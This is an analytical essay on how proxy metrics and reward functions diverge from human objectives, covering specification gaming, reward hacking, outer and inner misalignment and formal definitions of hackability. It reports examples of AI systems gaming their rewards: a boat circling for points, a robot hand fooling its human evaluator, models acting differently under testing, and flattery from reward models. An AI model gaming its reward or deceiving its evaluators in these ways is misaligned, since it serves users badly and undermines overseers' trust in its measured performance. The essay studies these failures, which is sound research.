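# How the metrics AI systems optimise diverge from what people want, and how this relates to goal misspecification

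## From what people want to what a machine optimises

Developers use numbers such as error rates, rewards, benchmark scores and customer ratings to train AI systems, compare them and decide which to release. Each number stands in for something people care about that is harder to measure, such as a correct diagnosis or a helpful answer. The *human objective* is the outcome that the people concerned care about, whether or not anyone can measure it. A *proxy metric*, or proxy, is a measurable quantity used in its place. Because the two can differ, a system can have an excellent score on the proxy and still serve people badly.

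Researchers have many names for this problem. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists misspecification, outer misalignment, specification gaming, reward hacking and "goodharting" among them, and treats them as terms for a similar failure, though they may differ in technical detail. *Goal misspecification*, one of the broader terms, means giving a system an objective that ranks outcomes differently from how the people who set it intended.

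The difficulty of specifying what we want is older than computing. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) compares it to the story of King Midas and to what economists call principal–agent problems, where one person delegates a task to another whose understanding or incentives differ. It also describes a captive dolphin in Mississippi that earned fish by bringing trash to its handler. The dolphin began storing trash in a corner and tearing off small pieces, earning a fish for each one. With machine learning, the designer also usually has to write the objective as mathematics, and a computer then searches very quickly for whatever improves the number.

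### How a score shapes a model

A machine-learning *model* is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Instead of setting these by hand, the developer chooses an objective function, a formula for grading the model's outputs. *Optimisation* is the repeated adjustment of the parameters to improve the grade. If the formula measures error, engineers call it a loss and try to reduce it; if it measures success, they call it a *reward* and try to increase it. Both are *training signals*, meaning proxies that directly change the model during training. Large language models are first trained to predict the next word of a text. Rudner and Toner point out that even this objective is a proxy for giving a sensible response to any prompt, and a surprisingly good one.

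In *reinforcement learning*, a system acts, receives reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned it. The system's *policy* gives the probability of each possible action in every situation. For a program that plays a video game, the situation is the state of the game and the action is a move of the controls. For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the next piece of text. Training changes the policy, and the human objective affects training only through the reward.

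A computer can calculate the reward in a game, but nobody has a formula for "be helpful", so developers often build a *reward model*. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and its prediction, a single number, becomes the reward. Training with this reward is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In its standard form, training maximises the reward model's score minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model that training started with (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*). Developers also use AI judges in place of the human raters. For mathematics and programming, they use automatic checkers that give a reward when the final answer is right or the code passes its tests.

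### The boat race

*Faulty reward functions in the wild*, an OpenAI blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei (December 2016), describes the classic example, a reinforcement-learning agent that played the boat-racing computer game CoastRunners. Most people think the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game rewards players for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, and they included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games.

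The agent steered into an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and repeatedly knocked over the same three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) notes that a researcher who only wants algorithms that are good at getting reward can take the boat's circling as a good sign. It is a problem for someone who wants the race finished. The paper attributes the circling to reward shaping, which gives small rewards on the way to a goal so that the task is easier to learn. OpenAI's simpler account is that the target points were the game's scoring system, which the researchers adopted without noticing how much a boat could score while ignoring the course.

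The same number served as both the reward and the benchmark, so anyone who looked only at the benchmark would have ranked the burning boat above a person who finished the race. The problem is obvious to anyone who watches the video, but most metrics have no video to check them against.

Clark and Amodei suggested having agents imitate human players, adding human feedback, or inferring a "common sense" reward from many similar games, and warned that these methods might have faults of their own. Developers have since adopted human feedback on a large scale, and it does have faults. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to hover between the object and the camera, which fooled the human evaluator. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech given nine years after the post, Clark (2025) saw no difference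 between the boat and a language model trained on a reward that merely correlates with being helpful. The structural comparison seems right, but one boat in one game is very weak evidence of how often language models go wrong.

### A support assistant

Suppose a software company puts an AI assistant on its help desk. Customers want their problems solved, but the company cannot observe this directly, because customers stop writing both when a problem is solved and when they give up. So it trains the assistant on a reward based on two things it can measure, closed tickets and the ratings customers give at the end of the chat.

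Before this training, the assistant closes 70 of every 100 tickets and solves the customer's problem in 60. Afterwards, it closes 90 but solves only 50. It now readily sends a plausible help article, says the issue is resolved and invites the customer to open a new ticket for anything else. Ratings also rise, because the assistant is friendly and customers rate the chat before trying the fix. Every figure the manager sees has improved, even though ten more customers in every 100 still have their problem.

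### What can go missing on the way

Seven stages lead from what customers want to what they get: the human objective, the developer's intention, the training signal, the goal the model learns, the model's behaviour, the selection metric, and the outcome for users. Rudner and Toner use three terms for the middle stages. The *ideal specification* is what the designer wants, the *design specification* is the proxy that the designer builds into the system, and the *revealed specification* is what the system does in the world. Their scheme starts with what the designer wants, which can already differ from what customers want.

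The help-desk company may chiefly want cheaper support, in which case a reward that captured its intention perfectly would still miss what customers want. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a report on research priorities in AI safety, separates specification, which defines the desired behaviour, from validation, the engineering term for ensuring that the specification meets the needs of the user, the developer or society. Those needs often conflict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise defines misalignment as conflict with human intentions, which may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Users' own wishes can also be incomplete, or can change as they use the system, which leaves no fixed target to optimise.

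Designers lose part of what they intend when they have to write it down as a training signal. Rudner and Toner's example is a robot that should move a mug promptly without breaking anything. The designer might turn this into a formula that rewards distance from other objects and penalises slowness and wrong placement. Whatever the formula leaves out has no effect on training. Krakovna and colleagues describe a case where a single omission was enough to produce the wrong behaviour. Researchers wanted a red Lego block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent flipped the red block over.

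Learned and automatic rewards also miss some of what people want, and Wang and colleagues describe what each kind misses. A reward model reduces varied, context-dependent judgements to one number, which a confident tone or neat formatting may raise because raters tended to approve of these features. An AI judge passes on its own blind spots. A checker that looks only at the final answer gives the same reward for sound reasoning and for a lucky guess with invented steps. Wang and colleagues argue that any such evaluator gives equal scores to behaviours that people would rank very differently, just as the help desk's count of closed tickets treats solved and abandoned problems alike.

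A model can learn something unintended even when its training signal is correct. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that was rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert that knew the order moved through the same space, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that took the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one, even though it received negative reward for doing so. Similarly, if the help desk somehow rewarded only problems that were really solved, but nearly all its training tickets were about forgotten passwords, the assistant might learn to offer everyone a password reset. "Goal" is a loose word for what a model learns in these cases. According to the Singapore report, scientists still largely don't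 understand what coherent goals, if any, today's leading systems have, so much safety research looks only at whether a system behaves as intended.

Behaviour can also fall short for reasons unrelated to goals. A model may lack knowledge, or receive an input unlike anything in its training. An assistant that relies on an out-of-date product manual will give bad advice even if its objective is right. So bad behaviour alone is poor evidence of a bad metric.

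A *selection metric* is a proxy, such as a benchmark score, that people use to choose between models but don't train on directly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on benchmarks and similar evaluations, although these vary a great deal in quality. Benchmark questions can leak into the training data and inflate the scores, and some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Selection is also hard to separate from training, because developers typically alternate between training and testing until the results satisfy them. If the help-desk company tries five versions of its assistant and keeps the one that closes the most tickets, it has optimised for closures even if the reward never included them.

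The same report describes an "evaluation gap", in which performance in pre-release tests often seems to overstate how useful a system is in practice, because the tests do not capture the full complexity of real tasks. Rudner and Toner worry most about misspecifications that become apparent only over long periods or at large scale. They cite recommendation systems on social media, where optimising for engagement appears to have promoted extremist content to some users. For the help desk, the equivalent would be customers who cancel a year later without complaining.

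### Errors that were there already, and errors that optimisation makes

Suppose that every solved problem on the help desk also ends in a closed ticket. Before training, 10 tickets in 100 were closed with the problem unsolved. That is a *static error*, a mismatch between proxy and human objective that exists before anyone optimises the proxy. After training, there were 40 such tickets. The extra 30 are *optimisation-induced divergence*, a mismatch that appears or grows because the proxy is being optimised. The share of closed tickets that meant a solved problem fell from about 86 percent (60 out of 70) to about 56 percent (50 out of 90). This weakening of the link between a proxy and its goal, once the proxy becomes a target, is a *Goodhart effect*. A careful manager could have audited the metric before training, found it quite good, and still got this result.

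Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found the same thing in simulation. In one setting, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic among many human drivers. The true aim is a short total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. When the self-driving cars followed a common model of human driving, higher speeds went with shorter commutes. When reinforcement learning optimised speed, this correlation broke down and commutes became longer than under the human-driving model. The same pattern appeared in simulations of pandemic policy and blood-glucose control, and in a language model trained on human feedback. Because the settings came largely from an existing collection of reward-hacking problems, the results show how a sensible proxy can fail but are little evidence of how many do.

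Static error can do damage without any such breakdown. Rudner and Toner describe an Amazon recruiting tool that learned from the résumés of people the company had hired before. Similarity to past hires was already a poor measure of a candidate's strength, and the tool reproduced the company's gender imbalance, marking down résumés that contained the word "women's". A better optimiser would have copied the imbalance more closely. In other cases, a stronger optimiser can make a small flaw serious. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a very good algorithm may find an intricate, unintended solution to a slightly wrong specification, where a weaker algorithm would miss it and stay closer to what the designer meant.

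Telling the two apart requires comparing the new assistant's results with how the old one would have done on the same tickets. If the number of solved problems falls in the same month that the company launches a buggy new product, the training may not be the cause.

### Outer and inner misalignment

AI safety researchers often divide these failures into two types. *Outer misalignment* is a mismatch between the training objective and what people intended. *Inner misalignment* is a mismatch between the goal a trained model has learned and the training objective. An assistant that closes tickets because closures earned reward appears to be outer misaligned, while one that was rewarded for real solutions but learned to offer everyone a password reset appears to be inner misaligned. Researchers disagree about where the boundary between the two lies. Neither definition includes the selection metric,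 or customers whose interests the developer never intended to serve.

That leaves three questions. How does a proxy that looked sound come to diverge from the human objective? Is this divergence the same as outer misalignment, and how does it differ from inner misalignment? And how much of it did people who study Goodhart's law, incentives and measurement explain before it appeared in AI systems?

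## What it means for a metric to diverge from its goal

In the help desk example, the proxy and the goal were both numbers of tickets, so the difference between them was meaningful. Most proxies are harder to compare with their goals. A reward model's score has no unit and helpfulness isn't a number, so we can't subtract one from the other. Researchers have proposed several exact definitions of divergence, but these conflict even in ordinary cases.

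All the definitions assume a *true reward*, an imagined number that measures the human objective perfectly. Nobody can compute it for a real chatbot. Theorists use it to state their definitions, and experimenters substitute a measurement that is better than the metric being optimised.

### Score differences and orderings

Wang and colleagues call a proxy reward misspecified if it doesn't rank outputs in the same order as the true reward, for example if it gives the worse of two answers the higher score. They also define a *proxy gap*, the true reward of an output minus its proxy reward, and describe the various kinds of reward hacking as ways of exploiting this gap.

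These two ideas conflict. Adding 5 to every proxy score changes the gap for every output, but it doesn't change the ordering or anything an optimiser would do. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, makes the same point about a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Every proxy score is wrong, but choosing the highest-scoring of many answers cannot systematically make the results worse.

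Some researchers still define hacking by the gap alone. For Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, it occurs when the proxy reward for some action in some situation is far above the true one. Singha measures a policy's misalignment as the average size of the gap, ignoring its sign, over everything the policy does. Three invented policies show what can go wrong with this:

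| Policy | Proxy score | True value | Proxy minus true | Ten times the proxy, minus true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 3 | −1 | 17 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 28 |

A is the worst of the three for the people concerned and B is the best, but judged by the size of the gap, A is perfectly aligned and B and C are equally misaligned. Multiplying the proxy by ten makes every gap much larger, although an optimiser would still choose the same policy.

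Two rewards can also be almost equal in number and still produce opposite assistants, as with a reward of 0.001 for each solved ticket and a penalty of 0.001 for each solved ticket. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of example to reject raw distances between reward functions. It cites a theorem that only three kinds of change to a reward leave its ordering of policies intact: multiplying it by a positive number, adding bonuses for progress that cancel out if the agent goes back, and moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. The boat's targets gave reward again on every lap, so their bonuses did not cancel out.

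A useful measure of distance has to ignore these irrelevant differences. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a measure that ignores scale and progress bonuses. The STARC measures also ignore the remaining irrelevant difference, and they are proven to give upper and lower bounds on how much true reward someone could lose by optimising one reward in place of the other.

Plain subtraction is acceptable when the proxy and the true measure share a scale, as on the help desk. Wahi suggests also subtracting the gap that existed at the start, which separates static error from divergence caused by optimisation. Even then, Wahi advises reporting the two measures separately.

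### When a higher score can mean a worse result

A proxy can rank individual answers correctly and still give a worse assistant a higher score, because training changes the odds of every answer at once. Suppose a bad, a decent and an excellent answer have true values of 0, 6 and 10 and proxy scores of 0, 3 and 10, so the proxy ranks them correctly. An assistant that always gives the decent answer has a true value of 6 and a proxy score of 3. One that gives the bad or the excellent answer with equal odds averages 5 on both. The second assistant scores higher on the proxy, but users would be better off with the first.

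*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) therefore compares whole policies. It calls a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if they rank any two policies in opposite orders. B and C are such a pair, since moving from B to C raises the proxy from 2 to 3 and lowers the true value from 3 to 2. The definition applies even if no one ever makes that move. Wang and colleagues summarise it as the regime in which optimising the proxy lowers true performance, which is a stronger condition.

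Two rewards never conflict if they are *equivalent*, meaning that they order all policies identically, or if one of them is *trivial*, meaning that it gives every policy the same score. Skalse and colleagues asked whether there are more interesting cases, such as a rough version of the true reward that never ranks a worse policy above a better one.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. The proxy gives 1 point per room. If the robot simply picks a set of rooms, this proxy is crude but safe, because it never scores one set above another that is worth more. (If the kitchen were worth 3, it would fail: the attic and bedroom together would score higher than the kitchen alone, but be worth only 2.5.)

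The safe proxy becomes hackable if the robot can leave some of its choices to chance. Cleaning only the attic every day scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1. Cleaning only the kitchen, on nine days out of ten, scores lower, at 0.9, but is worth more, at 1.8.

Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards never conflict only if they are equivalent or one of them is trivial. This holds in any environment with finitely many states and actions, provided that every stochastic policy (one that chooses its actions by chance) is allowed. In the abstract, they shorten the result to the claim that one reward must be constant, which omits the case where the two are equivalent.

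The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected reward is a sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. If two non-trivial rewards, the proxy and the true reward, never conflict, then some policy is best on both and some policy is worst on both. Choosing between these two policies at random at the start gives a blend whose score rises steadily on both rewards as the probability of choosing the best policy increases. Any other policy ties with some blend on the proxy and with some blend on the true reward. If those were different blends, one halfway between them would beat the policy on one reward and lose to it on the other, which is a conflict. So they must be the same blend, and both rewards rank all policies by the same number, the probability of choosing the best policy in the matching blend.

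This version needs policies that can remember the opening coin toss. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same result for policies without memory and gives a more visual explanation. At each policy, there is a direction of change that raises the proxy reward fastest and a direction that raises the true reward fastest. Unless these directions always coincide, some small change to a policy will raise one reward and lower the other.

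It doesn't help to consider only policies that already score close to the maximum, or only those that are almost deterministic, since both groups still leave room for small changes in every direction. But if the list of policies is finite, such as five finished models, an imperfect but unhackable proxy exists except in a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* identifies. The benchmark a company uses may not be one of these proxies.

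Language models choose their words probabilistically, so in practice nearly every proxy for them is hackable, which makes the label a poor guide to danger. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict" and that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. A pair of policies counts even if training would never find one of them. Their example is an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. A tiny reversal also counts as much as a disastrous one. They suggest ignoring reversals below some threshold, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* develops a definition of this kind for errors in an agent's model of its environment.

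### Worse than what?

Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a definition closer to what people mean by hacking. People would not use the word for an agent trained on the negative of the true reward, even though the results would be terrible, because that reward was never a plausible proxy. They also would not use it for every mediocre result. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore used a *reference policy*, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning, to test whether a proxy is reasonable and to set the threshold for a bad outcome.

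A proxy reward passes their test if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy ends up with less true reward than the reference policy. Suppose A in the table is the reference and the proxy passes the test. Optimisation leads to C, which is worse than B but better than A, so this is not hacking. If the company had been running B instead, B would be the reference and C would count as hacking.

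In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object to this dependence on the reference. A policy can fall short of a very good reference and still do much more good than harm, and a single threshold cannot distinguish a slight shortfall from a huge one. They judge whether a system is detrimental by comparing its results with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. They similarly object that hackability does not establish whether the resulting policy helps or harms anyone.

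By design, the correlation test allows a proxy to be very wrong in situations that the reference policy rarely reaches. In the traffic simulation, the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps, which raised average speed by keeping the highway clear but left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation in ordinary driving did not reveal the problem. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the problem with a model that chooses among three answers, giving two of them 49 percent of the time each and the third 2 percent of the time. The proxy ranks the two common answers correctly but gives its highest score to the rare one, mainly because of a spurious feature, and strong optimisation moves the model towards that answer.

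If the trouble comes from leaving familiar territory, one remedy is to charge the policy for leaving it. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound that shows how much to charge. Measure gains over the reference policy in standard deviations, and write r for the correlation. Then:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) ÷ r

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the new policy's mix of situations and actions differs from the reference policy's. With a correlation r of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1.6 and a χ² of 4, the true gain is at least 0.5. If χ² rises to 9 with the same proxy gain, the bound falls to −0.25 and no longer rules out hacking. The paper derives a method that maximises the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ². The multiple is larger when the correlation is weaker.

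The usual penalty in training from human feedback also discourages drift, but it differs in two ways. First, it uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which penalises increases in previously rare behaviour much less. Raising the frequency of a behaviour from 1 percent to 50 percent gives a χ² of about 24 but a KL divergence of about 1.6. Second, it compares only the choice of action in each situation, not which situations the policy ends up in. In the blood-glucose simulation, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks almost the same as the reference by that comparison, yet the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. The second difference disappears for a chatbot that gives a single reply.

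The results were good but uneven. In the glucose simulation, the reference policy had a true reward of −72.6 (in thousands), and optimising the proxy without a penalty lowered it to −599. The usual KL penalty returned it only to about the reference level, at −73.4, while the new penalty raised it to −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, the new penalty improved on the reference policy only slightly, from −12.3 to −11.2, whereas training on the true reward gave −2.7. For the language model, the true reward was 16.4 for the reference policy, 9.2 after unpenalised training, 16.8 with the KL penalty and 16.9 with the new penalty. The difference between the two penalties is small, and the "true" reward here was only a larger reward model, which the researchers found that enough optimisation could also hack.

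*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) points out that Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the strength of the penalty, which a real developer cannot do. Liu and colleagues instead train the policy against the worst reward that would still have the assumed correlation with the proxy. This gave better worst-case results than the original method, but the developer still has to assume a correlation, and the paper says that nobody has a principled way to choose it.

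### Where the definitions disagree

If the help desk reports its closure count each month but nobody trains on the number or bases a decision on it, the count is still misspecified and almost certainly hackable. But because nobody has optimised it, its error is static and no hacking has occurred in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense.

Errors can also be harmless in a reward that developers do train on. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified model with a single prompt that wrong scores barely affect training if they fall on outputs the model rarely produces at first. Some errors even help, since giving a mediocre answer too low a score can stop the model from getting stuck on it. They criticise ranking accuracy, the standard test of reward models, for treating every wrong ordering as equally harmful. But their guarantee applies to a fixed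 length of training, and the wrongly scored outputs must be exponentially rarer the longer training runs. A rare error can therefore still do harm if training runs long enough, as in the example where an answer with a 2 percent chance ruins everything.

Next, suppose that training on some proxy raises the number of solved problems from 60 to 65 per hundred, when training on real solutions would have reached 80. Customers have gained 5 and missed out on another 15. This is not hacking under the reference-policy definition, and Marklund and colleagues would call it suboptimal but not detrimental. A developer who compared only the start and end of training could also miss *overoptimisation*, which means optimising a proxy past the point where the human objective starts to fall. If solved problems had climbed to 70 before falling back to 65 while the proxy kept rising, the company would have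 trained for too long. Wahi's signal for overoptimisation is a training step where the proxy goes up and the independently measured result goes down.

A proxy on a different scale is harmless if it simply multiplies the true scores by a positive constant. The ordering is identical, the correlation is 1 and the penalty in the bound is zero. A curved scale, like the one that scored a decent answer 3 when it was worth 6, keeps the order of single answers but can change the order of policies. This hardly matters if training can make the assistant give the excellent answer every time, because that policy is best on both measures. Otherwise, the proxy may favour the gamble, and a test that only compares pairs of answers would miss the problem.

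So the right definition depends on the decision. Someone designing a reward should ask whether it orders policies correctly, because that ordering determines where optimisation leads. Whether the reward is hackable determines whether it would be safe to optimise without any limit, and for a language model it nearly always wouldn't be. A company deciding whether to replace its current system needs the comparison with a reference policy, and has to justify its choice of reference. To decide when to stop training, it needs repeated measurements of the real outcome. A raw difference between scores isn't enough for any of these decisions, because it can change when nothing about the system has changed, and in the table it is zero for the worst policy.

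## When leaving something out of a metric does harm

Every practical metric omits something, and many omissions are harmless. A help desk that rewards solved problems can safely ignore the colour of the chat window. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) used a mathematical model to determine when an omission makes optimisation counterproductive. The proxy metric in their model accurately measures what it covers, and its only flaw is that it covers too few things. The model therefore excludes noise and rare extreme scores, which can also make a proxy diverge from its goal.

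### The model

A state of the world can be represented as a list of numbers, one for each feature that people care about. *True utility* is a single number for how good the state is, and it rises when one feature increases and the others stay the same. Raising any feature uses more resources, and a state is feasible only if its total resource use stays within a fixed limit. Each feature also has a floor, the lowest value it can take. An AI system changes the world step by step to raise a proxy that depends on only some of the features.

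Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Because users' attention and the interface's space are limited, the squares of the four values cannot add up to more than 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

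Suppose that the floors are zero and the platform starts with 3 for revenue, 3 for engagement quality, 6 for diversity and 6 for well-being, so true utility, their total, is 18. The system first uses up the spare resources and then takes a little from diversity and well-being. True utility peaks at 20, when all four features stand at 5. But the proxy is then only 10, and it can rise to about 14.1 if the system takes everything from diversity and well-being. True utility then also ends at about 14.1, below where it started. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulation, true utility also rose, levelled off and fell, and it eventually dropped below its starting point whichever two features they put in the proxy.

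### Why omitted features fall to the floor

To prove this, suppose the system settles in a state where well-being is still above its floor. Lowering well-being slightly would free some resources without changing the proxy, which doesn't depend on well-being. The system could use those resources to increase revenue a little, which would raise the proxy, so the state it settled in was not the proxy's maximum. The same reasoning applies to every omitted feature, so a system that settles at the proxy's maximum must leave all of them at their floors, however much people value them.

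The proof depends on competition for resources. On the help desk, finding the right answer takes effort that could go into closing another ticket. If an omitted feature needs no resources beyond those a measured one already uses, lowering it frees nothing and the theorem doesn't apply. The system must also be able to reach the proxy's maximum. The theorem doesn't specify how long that takes, and real training often stops well short of it.

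### From the floor to harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that a state with every omitted feature at its floor "may not even be suboptimal". The philosopher Sven Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, therefore lays out the argument against proxies as follows:

1. Maximising the proxy drives all omitted features to their floors.
2. It is bad for all omitted features to be at their floors.
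3. So maximising the proxy is bad.

The theorem establishes premise 1, but premise 2 is sometimes false. In one of Neth's examples, x and y can add up to at most 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y alone. If neither can go below zero, true utility is highest when x is 0 and y is 5, because both count equally towards the limit but a unit of y is worth twice as much. Maximising the proxy gives the same result, so leaving x out of it does no harm.

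Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell exclude such cases with a condition called *compactness*. For any level of true utility, the states that reach it within the budget, ignoring the floors, must form a set that includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must either exceed the budget or push true utility below the chosen level. The x + 2y example is not compact, because lowering x by 2 and raising y by 1 keeps utility the same and uses less of the budget, and this can be repeated forever. Compactness tends to hold when each extra unit of a feature adds less and less value for the budget it uses. They prove that it holds exactly when the following guarantee does: for any incomplete proxy and any level of true utility, however low, optimisation eventually ends at or below that level, provided that the floor of an omitted feature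 is low enough.

Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because of the proviso about floors. If an omitted feature cannot fall very far, losing all of it may do little damage, and compactness doesn't determine where the floors are. It is too strong because it rules out any true utility that has a lower limit. If utility can never fall below a certain level, every feasible state reaches that level, and the feasible states stretch to infinity once we ignore the floors. Yet a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth shows this by passing x + y through an S-shaped curve that squeezes all values between 0 and 1. Compactness then no longer holds, although the ranking of states and the proxy's behaviour stay the same.

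Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* requires that every feasible state with the highest true utility has at least one omitted feature above its floor. Maximising the proxy then cannot lead to the best state. *Actual Balance* requires that some omitted feature is above its floor today, and that every feasible state with this feature at its floor is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then makes things worse than doing nothing would. Neth gives the example of a university department that maximises its number of publications. It might gain from publishing more papers that are slightly less significant, but no number of papers would make up for losing significance altogether.

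Actual Balance comes close to assuming what it is meant to establish. Given premise 1, it amounts to the claim that no feasible gain elsewhere could make up for losing the omitted feature. Neth defends it by suggesting that the world is already somewhat well-rounded and that there is some reason for the way things are. That seems right for a service that works reasonably well, but much less convincing for one that is failing. Anyone who uses the argument against a particular metric has to show that Actual Balance holds in that case.

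### How much a proxy loses

Another of Neth's examples shows why the starting point matters. It has two features, x and y, which might be happiness and beauty. Neither can be negative, and the budget limits 2ˣ + 2ʸ to at most 20, so each further unit of a feature uses twice as much of the budget as the one before. True utility is x + y, and the proxy is x.

The best feasible state splits resources equally, with x and y both at about 3.32 and a total of 6.64. Maximising the proxy pushes y down to 0 and x up to about 4.25, which is then also the total. The table shows a system that spends any spare resources on x before it takes any from y.

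| | Start with x = 3, y = 3 | Start with x = 2, y = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total at the start | 6 | 4 |
| Total when spare resources run out | 6.58 | 6 |
| Total at the proxy's maximum | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Change from start to finish | −1.75 | +0.25 |

Actual Balance holds for the start at (3, 3), where the total is 6, and fails for the start at (2, 2), where it is 4, because a state without any y can have a total of at most 4.25. A better starting state leaves more to lose. The damage comes late on both routes. They pass through the state where x is 4 and y is 2, with a total of 6, and adding the last quarter of a unit of x then removes both remaining units of y.

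Neth defines *ideal proxy loss* as the true utility of the best feasible state minus the true utility at the proxy's maximum. In this example, it is about 2.4 from either starting point. *Actual proxy loss* uses the present state in place of the best feasible one, so it is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, from (2, 2). Minimal Balance guarantees a positive ideal loss, and Actual Balance guarantees a positive actual loss. Like actual loss, Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking compares the result of optimising the proxy with a starting point, which in their case is the reference policy.

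According to Neth, finding and maximising the true utility is better than maximising the proxy if doing so lowers utility by less than the ideal loss. This rule is sound when those are the only two choices, but someone at (3, 3) can also leave things alone, and the best state is only 0.64 better than that. If finding the best state lowered utility by 2, it would still be better than maximising the proxy, but worse than leaving things alone.

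### Neglect that stops short of the floor

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, only the proxy influences the system. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts an economic model of workers with measured and unmeasured tasks, and lets the AI system's behaviour depend partly on its evaluation and partly on what the developer wants. The system divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities, such as accuracy and tone, with diminishing returns on each. A number λ, between 0 and 1, describes how far the evaluation drives its behaviour. The system weights an unmeasured quality at 1 − λ times the weight the developer gives it, and a measured quality at the same amount plus λ times its weight in the evaluation.

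Suppose two qualities matter equally, each with a true weight of 1, and each equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The budget is 100 units of effort, λ is one half, and the evaluation covers only one of the qualities, also with a weight of 1. The measured quality then has an effective weight of 1 and the unmeasured one has 0.5, so the system divides its effort 80 to 20. The ideal even split would give a total quality of 14.1, but this split gives 13.4, about 5 percent less.

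Wang and Huang prove that this happens whenever the evaluation misses at least one quality and has some influence on behaviour. Unmeasured qualities never get more effort than in the ideal allocation, and total value is always lower. They conclude that reward hacking is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". They have proved that the ideal proxy loss is positive, but users may still be better off than before. If the system had previously divided its effort 90 to 10, for example, total quality would have risen from 12.6 to 13.4. Wang and Huang also accept that neglect is milder when effort on a measured quality improves an unmeasured one too.

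For prediction, Wang and Huang offer a *distortion index*, the effective weight of a quality divided by its true weight, which a developer could estimate before release. For example, if human raters struggle to tell an uncomfortable truth from a pleasing falsehood, a reward model trained on their ratings will give user satisfaction too much weight, and the index will predict flattery. The index is useful for ranking qualities that matter equally. But they also claim that a measured quality with an index below 1 gets too little effort. This is wrong, because what matters is how its index compares with the others. If the evaluation in the earlier example gave the measured quality a weight of 0.9, its index would be 0.95, yet it would still get 78 units of effort instead of the ideal 50.

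They also argue that the problem gets worse as AI agents get more tools, because each interaction between tools is something else to get right. If every pair interacts, ten tools create at least 55 qualities to check and a hundred tools create at least 5,050. Evaluation budgets are unlikely to grow that fast, so the share of qualities that the evaluation covers falls towards zero. The argument about coverage is convincing, but greater distortion doesn't follow from it, even in their own model. With 100 equally important qualities, only one of them measured, and the other numbers as before, the loss is about half a percent, because nearly all the effort goes to the 99 unmeasured qualities, which the system still weighs correctly against one another. Real agents may well get worse with more tools, and Wang and Huang suggest a good way to test this, by giving the same model more tools and measuring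 the qualities that its evaluation ignores.

### If there is no single true utility

This assumes that true utility exists. People contradict themselves and change their minds, and anyone inferring their values has to make choices with no single right answer. If there is no fact about what people really want, it is unclear what the proxy diverges from.

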